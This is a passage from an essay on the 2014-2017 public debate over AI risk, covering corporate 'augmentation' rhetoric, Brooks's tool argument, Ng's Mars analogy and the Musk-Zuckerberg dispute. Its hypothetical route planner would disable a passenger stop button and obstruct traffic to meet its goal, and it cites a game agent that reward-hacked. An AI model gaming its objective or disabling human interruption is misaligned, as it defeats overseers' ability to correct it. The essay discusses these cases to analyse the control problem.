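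Crawford's remark about affluent white men may explain why some people worried about superintelligence rather than other risks, but it isn't evidence about whether they were right. If a superintelligence escaped control, it would also harm people who had not been discussing it.

The two concerns also overlap technically, as one of Crawford and Calo's own cases shows. Researchers had trained a program to predict which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, though they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care. The program had learned correctly from incomplete data. This is a small example of the gap between a stated goal and an intended one, and it supports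 the council's view that work on today's failures can help with later ones. But the two concerns need different solutions. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to examine hospital guidelines and insurance rules, and to consult the people affected. This could well have exposed the mistake about asthma, but it would do little to control a system capable of resisting correction.

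## Companies describe AI as a tool that augments people

In the summer of 2016, IBM responded to the White House's request for comments on AI. Its researchers objected to the name "artificial intelligence" and preferred "augmented intelligence". niepelt.ch's *Cognitive Computing* quotes a passage in which they contrasted systems that extend human expertise with attempts to replicate all of human intelligence. *Augmentation* here means using AI to extend what people can do rather than to replace them. Like ITIF's comparison of AI with shovels, the word presents AI as a tool that its user controls, but it is friendlier.

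The idea was over fifty years old. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published "Man-Computer Symbiosis" in 1960. He imagined human brains and computers "coupled together very tightly", as the National Endowment for the Humanities' *The Partnership* (2018) recounts. Two years later Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, wrote a report called *Augmenting Human Intellect*. But Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He thought machines might one day outdo the brain at most of what it does, and that the partnership might last 10 years or 500 before then.

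### IBM's promise

IBM was more confident than Licklider. In the closing remarks of its submission, which WRAL TechWire reprinted, IBM's researchers wrote that AI's benefits "far outweigh its risks", and that the risks were often overstated and were manageable. Guruduth Banavar, who had signed FLI's January 2015 letter, presented the submission to the public. In *Charting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Banavar (2016) wrote that AI systems were powerful tools that needed great care, and that people would learn to trust them as they had learned to trust cash machines and car brakes, because "we trust things that behave as we expect them to." Bostrom, however, worried about a system that behaves as expected until it is powerful enough to do otherwise.

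IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 17 January 2017, "We say cognitive, not AI because we are augmenting intelligence", according to WRAL TechWire's *IBM CEO lays out AI development principles* (2017). She announced three principles: purpose, transparency and skills. On the first, IBM's *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era* states that the company's systems exist to augment human intelligence and "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". They would become part of the products and processes of business, all of which "will and should remain within human control".

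That sentence combines a wish with a forecast. Everybody in the dispute agreed that AI *should* remain within human control, but the control problem is about whether it *will*. IBM wrote that its position rested on science as well as principle, but cited no science. It also paired consciousness with independent agency, though only agency bears on the danger, since a machine could pursue a goal without being conscious or be conscious without doing anything. IT World Canada's headline, *IBM CEO assures us that AI won't attain consciousness*, mentioned only consciousness.

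In the 2016 submission, IBM's own researchers had predicted that AI would gradually progress from tool to assistant, collaborator, coach and finally mediator. The last two roles differ from a tool's, because a coach tells people what to do and a mediator settles matters between them.

### Microsoft, Google and the Partnership on AI

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made a similar case in "The Partnership of the Future", an essay in the online magazine *Slate* in June 2016. He opened by complaining about "unsettling headlines" on computers that beat people at games (quoted in Eponymous Pickle's *Cooperation of Humans and AI*, 2016). He wrote that the future was not "about human vs. machine" (reported in 9News' *Microsoft's Nadella says 'A.I. must guard against bias'*). In his proposal, people would contribute creativity and empathy, machines would contribute computing power,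 and together they could work on poverty, disease and ignorance (summarised in ASU News' *In the news*, 2016).

Nadella also wanted rules for the people who design AI, and Microsoft repeated them in its submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Under these rules, AI should, among other things, assist humanity, protect privacy, guard against bias, and be accountable "so that humans can undo unintended harm". Microsoft was less sure of itself than IBM, and relayed Eric Horvitz's warning that engineers cannot model every way a system might fail. He wanted research on systems that notice when something is wrong, ask a person for help, and choose the cautious option even when it has drawbacks.

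In June 2016 Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Sebastian Thrun, who had founded Google's self-driving car project, told readers of *Fortune* to stop "freaking out" about AI. They thought doomsday scenarios deserved some consideration but no panic, and pointed to Google's research on how people could interrupt an AI system. X, Alphabet's laboratory for ambitious projects, endorsed all five research problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in its submission to the White House. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, more bluntly called AI systems "simply tools".

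The language also spread beyond company representatives. In *Remarks on AI* (2017), Daniela Rus called AI "just a tool" that is neither good nor bad in itself. Rus ran the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and she saw it as part of her job to understand people's fears and give them some perspective.

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI. *AI Will be A Partnership of Man And Machine* (Singh, 2017) describes it as a body to design best practices for developing the technology. The companies also wanted it to improve public understanding of AI and to give them a place to discuss AI's effects with outsiders. Its founding tenets included a commitment, which FLI could also have endorsed, to AI that is robust and trustworthy and operates within secure constraints. The Partnership had no power over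 its members, but the companies' decision to form it shows that they saw problems they could not solve by calling AI a tool.

### Rodney Brooks's case

Rodney Brooks had argued for the tool view in November 2014 better than any of the companies did. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and then ran Rethink Robotics, which made factory robots. In his essay, Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he responded to the first wave of warnings with "relax".

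Brooks thought the Roomba had perhaps more volition than any other robot in the world. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around moved furniture, and avoids falling down stairs. When a sensor picks up the sound of dirt rattling in the airflow, the robot circles the spot until the noise drops below a set level. But it has no concept of people or houses, and it treats a person like any other obstacle.

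In Brooks's view, deep learning had not changed this. A program could learn to label pictures of cats without knowing that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it had no goals or wants. He also doubted that faster computers would be enough. People had flown winged aircraft for over a hundred years before researchers got one to land on a branch like a bird, which took new mathematics as well as computing power. The Cyc project had spent twenty years collecting millions of common-sense statements, and still no AI system had even a simple understanding of the world. A malevolent AI would need an intention to do harm, a deep understanding of people, and hands or other tools to outmanoeuvre them. Brooks thought each of these was much harder than landing on a branch. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, thirty years of work might produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard".

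Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, explained that so many clever people thought otherwise because we judge machines as we judge people, an explanation Atkinson later borrowed. A person who can beat Lee Sedol at Go will also notice if the building is on fire, but AlphaGo would not.

Two other arguments strengthen the tool view. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, pointed out in 2012 that Google Maps calculates and displays a route but does nothing to make you take it. A far more intelligent program of that kind might simply give better answers, and a person would still decide whether to act on them. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that harm requires a device that acts in the world. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) imagined a swarm of cheap, 3D-printed assassination drones. He thought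 it didn't matter whether terrorists or an AI had sent them, because society would have to keep such drones from spreading either way. He considered worrying about the algorithm a distraction.

Together, these arguments describe a safe arrangement in which the software has no aims, a person reviews its proposals, and society controls the dangerous machinery.

### Harm without malice

Brooks gave good reasons to think that no robot of 2014 could be malevolent, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on malevolence. Brooks's own vacuum cleaner, the Roomba, helps show why. He remarked that it has no idea that its "real mission" is to clean people's houses. It has only a sensor reading and a level to get below. This hardly matters in a machine so weak that it can lower the reading only by picking up the dirt. A far more capable machine with the same instruction could muffle the sensor, or lock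 out the people who bring in the dirt, without disliking them or being aware of itself.

A machine would have to know that people exist in order to lock them out, so Brooks's argument holds on this point. A machine would also have to understand the world well to cause large-scale harm by pursuing a badly stated goal. But this is a claim about what AI will be able to do and when, so the argument that AI is a tool again depends on the argument that dangerous AI is far off. Understanding people also doesn't make a machine adopt their wishes as its goal.

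Brooks thought the necessary understanding was most likely centuries away, but his evidence for that is weak. He cited a study of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and many of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", which is as good a reason to distrust his own forecast as the shorter ones.

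AI also differs from ordinary tools in who chooses the means. A person using a shovel decides on every movement. FLI explained in its submission to the White House that engineers give an AI system a goal and leave it to find a method they have not specified in advance. People use AI for this ability, but it also means the system can do something nobody wanted.

Human review helps, but less than Karnofsky's example suggests. In a chapter of *Superintelligence* on "tool" AI, Bostrom argued that software searching a huge range of possible plans may return one that meets the stated criterion in a way its users never considered. If the plan is complicated enough, they may carry it out without seeing what is wrong with it. Lanier's safeguard has a similar weakness, because a capable system might gain access to machinery its makers never connected to it, by persuading somebody or breaking into a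 computer.

### A route planner that is allowed to drive

The arrangement is also hard to maintain, because users benefit from letting a tool act on its own. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made this case in 2016 in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". An *agent* here is a system that takes actions towards a goal, whereas a tool only offers answers. An agent is cheaper and faster because it doesn't wait for a person's approval. Branwen argued that it can also become more intelligent, because it can choose which experiments to run and which data to collect, and so learn more than a system limited to what people give it.

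Suppose the route planner in Karnofsky's example has one goal, to minimize journey time. It finds a 20-minute route to the airport along a main road and an 18-minute route past a school, and it recommends the faster one. At three in the afternoon, the driver knows children are leaving the school and takes the main road instead. The driver's choice makes up for a goal that left out the children.

The owner then lets the planner drive, which is sensible because the driver was accepting almost every suggestion anyway and would rather sleep. A taxi company would save a wage by doing the same, and if it required human approval at every junction, it would lose customers to competitors that didn't. But now the car goes past the school, because 18 is less than 20. The engineers notice and add a penalty for schools. They find that the car also brakes late and squeezes into small gaps, each of which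 saves a few seconds, so they add penalties for those too. This is ordinary engineering, and it works as long as each mistake is small and the car accepts the correction.

Finally, the company puts one much more capable planner in charge of every car in the city and lets it experiment. The planner can now send empty cars to hold up traffic on one road so that its passengers move faster on another. It might also find that journeys take longer when passengers press the stop button, so a button that doesn't work would improve its only measure of success. The engineers could rule this out, but only if they anticipated it before the planner found it. The planner is no more malicious than it was when it recommended routes to a driver.

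No real route planner is going to threaten humanity, and the last step assumes abilities that no system had in 2016. But the pressure to hand over control was already visible. In its submission to the White House, AAAI warned of a dangerous "arms race" in high-speed trading to make decisions as quickly as possible. FLI predicted that there would be "efficiency pressures" to depend on systems too complex to understand.

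Governments can resist such pressure. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at the University of Maryland, suggested in his submission that they use licensing and payment rules to favour AI that assists doctors over AI that replaces them. A similar rule could keep a person in charge of the steering wheel. But then augmentation is a policy that somebody has to choose, pay for and enforce, and the companies were describing it as a fact about the technology. (By 2026 they were selling AI agents widely, and a later section looks at how those agents have behaved.)

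### Two fears and one answer

The companies used the word "augment" to calm fears about both jobs and control. At Davos, Rometty assured business leaders that there would be no robot takeover and tried to ease fears that AI would displace workers entirely (Zillman, 2017, *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover*). When the moderator at the Aspen Ideas Festival asked Nadella about jobs, he replied that the real need was for guidelines for AI's creators (Huddleston and Murray, 2016, *CEO Daily*).

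The fear of losing jobs to AI is separate from the fear of losing control of it. An AI that left every job intact could still mislead the people working beside it, so evidence that AI creates jobs has no bearing on whether it will stay under control.

IBM claimed that AI might "displace jobs to other activities" but would not replace them. In Cutting Tool Engineering's *Q&A with Rethink Robotics founder Rodney Brooks* (2016), Brooks compared his robots to an electric drill, which "doesn't replace a contractor". But a tool that doesn't replace the person using it can still reduce the number of people needed. If a program lets a radiologist read twice as many scans, a hospital needs half as many radiologists for the same number of scans, and it keeps them all only if cheaper scans double the demand. The program would augment the radiologists who stay even if the others lost their jobs. Motherboard,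 reporting on Brooks's 2014 essay, described his factory robot Baxter as a machine "whose only function is putting people out of work". This was unkind, but factory owners were presumably buying Baxter to save labor.

### What the companies had to sell

IBM had a strong commercial interest in describing AI as a tool that augments people. Rometty had made AI central to an attempt to restart the company's growth, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty lays out guidelines for ethical AI development* (2017), and she called IBM "the AI platform for business". Managers are more likely to buy a system marketed as a help to their staff than one that might replace the managers themselves. IBM paid for a 2017 article on the military news site Defense One that presents the difference between "augmented" and "artificial" as critical. Under the principle of transparency, Rometty's announcement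 also made a mainly commercial promise that clients would keep ownership of their business models and intellectual property.

IBM's researchers went further in the 2016 submission, urging policymakers to make "cognitive computing", IBM's own name for what it was selling under the Watson brand, the main thrust of AI policy. IBM's *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing* listed return on investment and new market opportunities among the measures of success, along with curing diseases and saving lives.

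IBM's commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence behind its forecast about control, and IBM supplied very little. The forecast could still be true, and a company that made dangerous products would eventually lose customers. Microsoft and Alphabet also had products to sell, and they still told the White House that AI safety needed research.

### The same companies in 2025 and 2026

Under Rometty, IBM later sharpened its wording to "augment—not replace—human intelligence". But in 2023 her successor, Arvind Krishna, said he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30% of IBM's roughly 26,000 back-office workers within five years. When the second Trump administration asked for advice on AI policy, IBM (2025) recommended a "permissive regulatory regime", which it expected to bring a "Golden Age" of innovation and prosperity.

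Microsoft now sends two messages about whether AI will replace people. In *Satya Nadella's Insights on the Future of Organic Intelligence (OI)*, Feldstein (2026) credits Nadella with an alternative to the story that AI makes people obsolete, so Nadella's theme has changed little since the *Slate* essay. But Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and helped lead the Partnership on AI when it began, went on to run Microsoft's AI division. In November 2025 he announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", which he promised would stay under human control. A few months later, according to a Fortune headline, he expected AI to take over all white-collar work within 18 months.

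## Andrew Ng, Mark Zuckerberg and the dispute with Elon Musk

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and led Google Brain, Google's deep learning project, before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in 2014. He compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and he kept using the comparison for at least two years.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng's Mars comparison goes back at least to an interview with the website Fusion, which Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) linked to on 27 February 2015. In the full text, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People might live on Mars in a few hundred years, and some of them might be dying of pollution, but "it's just not productive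 to work on that right now." The phrase "killer robots" appeared only in the headline, but Ng later adopted it. Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016) quotes the familiar version: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." This wording was unfortunate because campaigners also used "killer robots" to mean autonomous weapons, which the signatories of FLI's second letter expected within years.

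Ng backed up the joke by comparing translation programs with people. The programs had been trained on nearly all the texts that exist in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people. He concluded that people learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was too far away for him to know how to work on it.

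Like Brooks's warning against overrating a demonstration, this doesn't supply a date. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, an answer on Quora, Ng wrote that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come. He also told the interviewer in Ciencia en Canoa's *Andrew Ng* (2015) that he didn't know what would happen in five years. Given that uncertainty, he couldn't rule out a breakthrough in the next few decades. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, misjudged a much shorter period. According to Metz's *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), LeCun called a machine like AlphaGo unlikely two weeks before DeepMind announced it. AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion five games to none.

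Ng was more persuasive about what work would be useful at the time. If future AI runs on algorithms that nobody has invented yet, safety work on current ones may be wasted. But some of the failures that worried Bostrom had already appeared on a small scale. OpenAI trained a program to score as many points as possible in a boat-racing game, and it got them by spinning in circles, ramming other boats and hitting stone walls. Researchers can study that mistake now, though a fix for it might not work on a superintelligence.

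The Mars comparison also makes waiting look safer than it may be. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum thread about "unfriendly AI", objected that Ng had picked a problem that would be absurd to work on until several other things had happened. Overpopulation would also build up slowly and visibly, giving settlers decades to react, whereas with AI the warning might come too late to prepare. If the control problem takes 30 years to solve, and the first clear signs of general AI appear 10 years before it arrives, researchers would have to start 20 years before they saw any sign. They could have waited another 270 years if Ng had known that the danger was 300 years off, but he didn't know that.

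Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster, argued along these lines at an Amazon conference in March 2018, warning that an arms race might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. Rodney Brooks told him, "This is something you have made up." Brooks had a point, since nobody had measured how long the safety work would take, but the lack of a measurement is no reason to assume it would be quick. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who told Metz that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme, wanted researchers to prepare while things were still calm.

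Unlike Atkinson, Ng took job losses seriously. He told Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that self-driving cars might affect 3.5 million American truck drivers, and he called talk of killer robots "an unnecessary distraction" from such problems. On Quora he claimed that fear was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", but he gave no example, and the White House wrote far more about jobs than about superintelligence in 2016.

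### Zuckerberg's case for optimism

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, first tried to change Musk's mind in private. On 19 November 2014 he invited Musk to dinner in Palo Alto with LeCun and three other colleagues. Musk was unmoved. LeCun later told Metz that Musk had said to them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Musk evidently saw no contradiction between fearing superintelligence and wanting self-driving cars, since a few weeks later he phoned LeCun to ask for the names of AI researchers who could work on Tesla's.

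Zuckerberg made his disagreement public in February 2016. In a speech at a mobile phone trade fair, he said that "we're nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works", and that most AI was pattern recognition (TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI*, 2016). In an interview with a German newspaper the same month, he said that "the default is that all the machines that we build serve humans" and that this should continue "unless we really mess something up". Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* describes him as finding Musk's reaction rather hysterical, though that word may be the reporter's.

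Ignorance about intelligence is not very reassuring, because engineers can build things by trial and error without understanding them. Zuckerberg told Congress in April 2018 that many of Facebook's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand". Bostrom worried about people messing something up. He and Zuckerberg disagreed about how easily that could happen and whether anyone could correct it afterwards.

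Zuckerberg also compared the warnings to someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day crash. He said that people built planes first and dealt with safety later, and that nobody would ever have built one if they had concentrated on safety first. This history is roughly right, but after each crash nearly everyone in the world was still alive to improve the design, which might not be true after a superintelligence escaped control.

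### Musk's speech to the governors

Musk also used aircraft as an example, but to argue for regulation. On 15 July 2017 he spoke to the National Governors Association in Rhode Island, where Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk said people wouldn't know how to react to AI until they saw robots "going down the street killing people", but much of his answer, as transcribed in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, was about regulation.

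Musk said that governments normally set up a regulator only after accidents, a public outcry and years of opposition from companies. He thought this had been bad but bearable with cars, planes, drugs and food, which harmed some people without threatening society as a whole. He called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and thought that rules made after the harm would come too late. He also thought that no company could slow down alone, because competitors would crush it and shareholders would complain. A regulator could tell all of them to "pause and make sure this is safe", and let them proceed only if it was convinced.

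The argument about competition is the better half of the speech because it doesn't depend on a date and it explains why well-meaning companies might take risks that none of them wanted. But Musk didn't help his case by moving from extinction to job losses and back within a few sentences, and by calling job losses "the scariest problem".

Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona was surprised that Musk wanted regulations "before we know exactly what we're dealing with" (KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017)). This objection is serious because a rule written in ignorance may ban the wrong thing. Musk answered that government should first understand the technology better (CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*), and he suggested an agency that would gain insight before making rules (Rose Law Group Reporter's *Arizona Governor Doug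 Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*). Governor John Hickenlooper of Colorado also argued for starting early, because regulating a technology already in use means taking something away from people who have it.

Musk had made two proposals. One, an agency to study AI, was modest and close to the monitoring that the White House had recommended in 2016. The other, a regulator that could hold every company back until it was convinced of safety, would be one of the most powerful in the country. Hagemann (2017), in *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center, responded to the stronger proposal and objected to "strict, preemptive regulations". By August Musk was emphasising the weaker one. On a Tesla earnings call, he said that insight "is different from oversight" and that he did not want to stop AI. He also complained of "straw man" reports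 (Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*). His complaint was fair with regard to stopping AI, but he had told the governors that companies might have to slow down.

### The broadcast of 23 July and the replies

Eight days after the speech, Zuckerberg took questions on Facebook Live. A viewer asked what he thought of an interview in which Musk had called AI his largest fear. IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* quotes his answer at length. He said he did not understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called doing so "pretty irresponsible". He agreed that people should be careful about what they build and how they use it, but he found arguments for slowing AI down "really questionable", because "if you're arguing against AI, then you're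 arguing against safer cars" and against better diagnosis for the sick.

Musk was trying to build safer cars himself, and on a later earnings call he scolded the press for ignoring the deaths that self-driving technology could prevent. Zuckerberg's reply works only if slowing the most dangerous kind of AI would also slow the development of self-driving cars.

On 25 July Musk wrote on Twitter, "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." That evening Zuckerberg published a post congratulating Facebook's researchers on an award at a computer vision conference. He didn't mention Musk, but Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, took the award as a hint that Zuckerberg knew more than Musk had suggested. Zuckerberg wrote again about health care and self-driving cars. He has remained an optimist, though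 Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that by August 2026 he was worried about "centralization" of AI.

Neither an award for computer vision nor an insult addresses the control problem. LeCun came closer to addressing it that month when he told NPR that the desire to dominate goes with testosterone, "which AI systems won't have", and not with intelligence. This is a good reply to films about robot takeovers, but Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis doesn't depend on any desire to dominate.

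### What a year's delay would cost

Zuckerberg's claim about cars is an opportunity-cost argument. The following calculation illustrates it with numbers but is not an estimate.

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2017. Suppose that self-driving cars would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and that regulation delays the cars by a year. The delay then costs 18,500 lives. (If drivers adopt the cars gradually, the deaths are spread over many years, but the total is the same as long as the whole process simply starts a year later.) Now suppose that the extra year also lets researchers make AI safer, and so lowers the chance that AI kills everybody. With about 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

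fall in the chance of extinction × 7.5 billion > 18,500

The year has to lower the chance by more than about 1 in 400,000. If the chance starts at Soares's illustrative five percent, that is only one part in 20,000 of it.

How strongly this calculation favors Musk depends heavily on which benefits it includes. If the year's delay also held back medical advances, bringing the total to 10 million deaths worldwide, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 750 to save more lives than it lost. If that chance started at five percent, the delay would have to remove about a thirty-seventh of it. A well-used year might do that, but it is no longer obvious.

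Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the danger, not only on how large the danger is. The delay may achieve nothing if nobody uses the extra year for safety work, and it could make things worse if only the careful companies wait. But anyone who counts the future generations that extinction would prevent should accept far more delay for the same reduction in risk.

It is also doubtful that the cars would have to wait. A self-driving car is narrow AI, and a rule for the most capable general systems could leave it alone. But the separation would not be perfect, because both may depend on the same basic research. Ng expected the cars to take longer than most people thought for a different reason: machine learning gets from 90% to 99% accuracy fairly well, but has trouble reaching 99.99%. (A later section covers how far they have come.)

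The philosopher Nicholas Agar made a more careful version of Zuckerberg's argument in *Don't worry about superintelligence*. He accepted that there was some threat, but thought it rational to proceed as if people would solve the problem, and wrong to let very improbable disasters delay AI's benefits. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in 400,000 from one in 40 million, so he had reason to distrust a calculation that depends on such numbers. But it is reasonable to assume that people will solve a problem only if some of them are working on it.

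Safety research need not delay other AI work. By 2018 both DeepMind and OpenAI had safety groups alongside their other research. Safety research mainly takes people away from other projects, since a researcher who studies how to interrupt an AI system is not improving a program that diagnoses cancer. Ng called talent the scarcest resource in AI, according to Stanford GSB (2017), so this loss is real, but moving a few dozen researchers would hardly delay medicine by a year. Zuckerberg's argument therefore applied to Musk's call to "slow down", but not to the research that FLI had asked for in 2015.

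### Two billionaires in the news

Before the broadcast, some reporters had treated Musk's speech as a matter for government. NPR interviewed Hickenlooper about what states could do, and KPBS ran the interview under a headline about regulation. The tone changed after Musk's tweet. Samuelson (2017), in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, opened with "Popcorn, please" and called the tweet the latest punch in a fight. *Elon Musk dismisses Mark Zuckerberg's understanding of AI threat as 'limited'* advertised "tech billionaire beef", then argued that both men were missing the point because AI was already amplifying prejudice and could put millions out of work.

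Some of the coverage did include regulation. Samuelson mentioned Musk's call for it, and in August Korosec printed Musk's explanation of "insight" in full. But Vanian, writing the day after the tweet, compared the two men's temperaments and left regulation out. These few articles can't show how the press as a whole covered the dispute. The viewer whose question Zuckerberg answered hadn't asked about regulation either, and Zuckerberg objected to slowing AI down but did not discuss whether the government should study it. In their public exchange that July, Musk and Zuckerberg never reached the question of whether a government can regulate something it doesn't yet understand, which Ducey and Hickenlooper had at least considered.

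## What the critics shared and how far they slowed the concern

The same arguments recurred across episodes, but no two sets of critics used the same combination. In the table, a name means that only that person or company made the argument, and "partly" marks a weaker version.

| Episode | Distance | Tool | Cost of alarm | Opportunity cost | Expert opinion | Distraction from present harms | Policy wanted |
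|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF's award and "myths" report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | More AI research, including on safety; deal with risks as they arise |
| AI100's first report | Yes | Partly | Yes | Horvitz | Partly | No | Officials who understand AI; research on social effects; separate rules for each industry |
| Etzioni's survey | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | None at first; later, watching for early signs of general AI |
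| Obama and the White House | Yes | No | No | Furman | Yes | Partly | More research, help for workers, monitoring of progress, light regulation |
| IBM and other companies | Brooks | Yes | No | IBM | No | No | AI that augments people; for Microsoft and Alphabet, also safety research |
| Ng and Zuckerberg | Both | Zuckerberg | Both | Zuckerberg | No | Ng | Attention to jobs (Ng); no slowing of AI (Zuckerberg) |

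All six groups made the distance and opportunity-cost arguments, though usually only one person or company in a group made the second. If general AI came sooner than the critics expected, all six would lose the distance argument, whereas a failure of the tool argument would hardly affect Etzioni or the White House. None of the critics called for an end to AI safety research, and in three of the six episodes they called for more of it.

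The critics disagreed most about the harm that narrow AI was already doing. Atkinson called the fears about jobs, privacy and bias myths. The AI100 panel wanted more research on those subjects, and the White House made them its main concern. ITIF's position had hardly changed by December 2017, when its vice president, Castro, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In that testimony, *Digital Decision-Making*, Castro (2017) accepted that AI would displace some workers and asked for retraining and a strong safety net. But he thought companies would often correct biased software without regulation, because "one company's hidden biases are another company's business opportunities". If a lender's program wrongly rejected creditworthy members of a minority, a rival could win them as customers. But the rival would have to recognize that they were creditworthy, and if it trained its own program on similar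 records, that program might reject them too.

Crawford had complained that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from bias. Castro used the same argument against talk of bias and lost jobs, saying it drew attention away from the danger that China would overtake the United States in AI. Anyone can make this argument for the problem they care about most, so it needs evidence that attention to one problem reduced work on another.

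### The same few people

Some people took part in more than one of the six episodes, so these were not six independent judgements. Rodney Brooks, who had made the best case for the tool view in 2014, sat on the AI100 panel, and Atkinson thanked him for his input to the "myths" report. Etzioni was a member of the same panel when he surveyed AAAI's fellows in March 2016. Horvitz founded AI100 while working at Microsoft, and by that November he was also co-chair of the Partnership on AI. This overlap accounts for some of the agreement in late 2016 among a think tank, a Stanford panel and several companies that general AI was far off.

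The overlap doesn't show that anyone coordinated the pushback, because AI was a fairly small field and its members did not divide neatly into camps. Horvitz and Etzioni had both signed FLI's January 2015 letter, and Brynjolfsson, one of Atkinson's targets, served on the AI100 panel with Brooks.

Horvitz is the hardest of the critics to classify. IT Pro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* quotes him on the fear that people might lose control of AI: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." But he also expected machines to reach a human level of consciousness, so his optimism did not depend on the argument that advanced AI was far off. It rested on his belief that people would be "very proactive", which is what FLI was asking them to be.

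### Hearings in Washington and a report in London

The Senate held what its organisers called the first congressional hearing on AI on 30 November 2016. In his opening remarks, which his office published in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Senator Ted Cruz warned against ceding leadership in AI to China, Russia and other governments. According to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), Cruz also mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and asked whether Musk was right about "summoning the demon". The witnesses saw no imminent threat, and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon called existing systems "idiot savants" at best. But all the witnesses agreed that people should start thinking about such dangers now, which was also Muehlhauser's position.

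Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, which Musk then chaired with Sam Altman, was the witness most likely to press Musk's case. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he told the senators that "we're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones" and asked the government to monitor and forecast progress. He wanted developers to consider safety from the start, because the internet's designers had treated security as an afterthought and companies were still paying for it. But his written statement does not mention superintelligence or extinction. Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, listed the fear that AI systems might modify themselves as a direction for research, along with cyberattacks and unforeseen side effects. The control problem did reach Congress that day, but as an engineering topic in a hearing mostly about research funding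 and skilled workers.

British legislators went further. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) on 12 October, the same day as the White House's main report. One of the committee's 67 written submissions came from four organisations concerned with existential risk, including FLI and Bostrom's institute. The committee quoted a warning by Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake ever". It also said that a system that keeps changing as it learns is difficult to check, because an engineer's tests before release may no longer apply afterwards.

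The committee concluded that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but that scrutiny should begin at once. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The four organisations had also proposed a commission, modelled on the one that examined the ethics of test-tube babies in the 1980s. The committee's commission would advise the government on, among other things, "any regulation required on limits to" AI's progression. The American reports of 2016 contained no similar phrase about limits. However, the committee listed testing, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as the ethical issues that most needed attention, and left out superintelligence.

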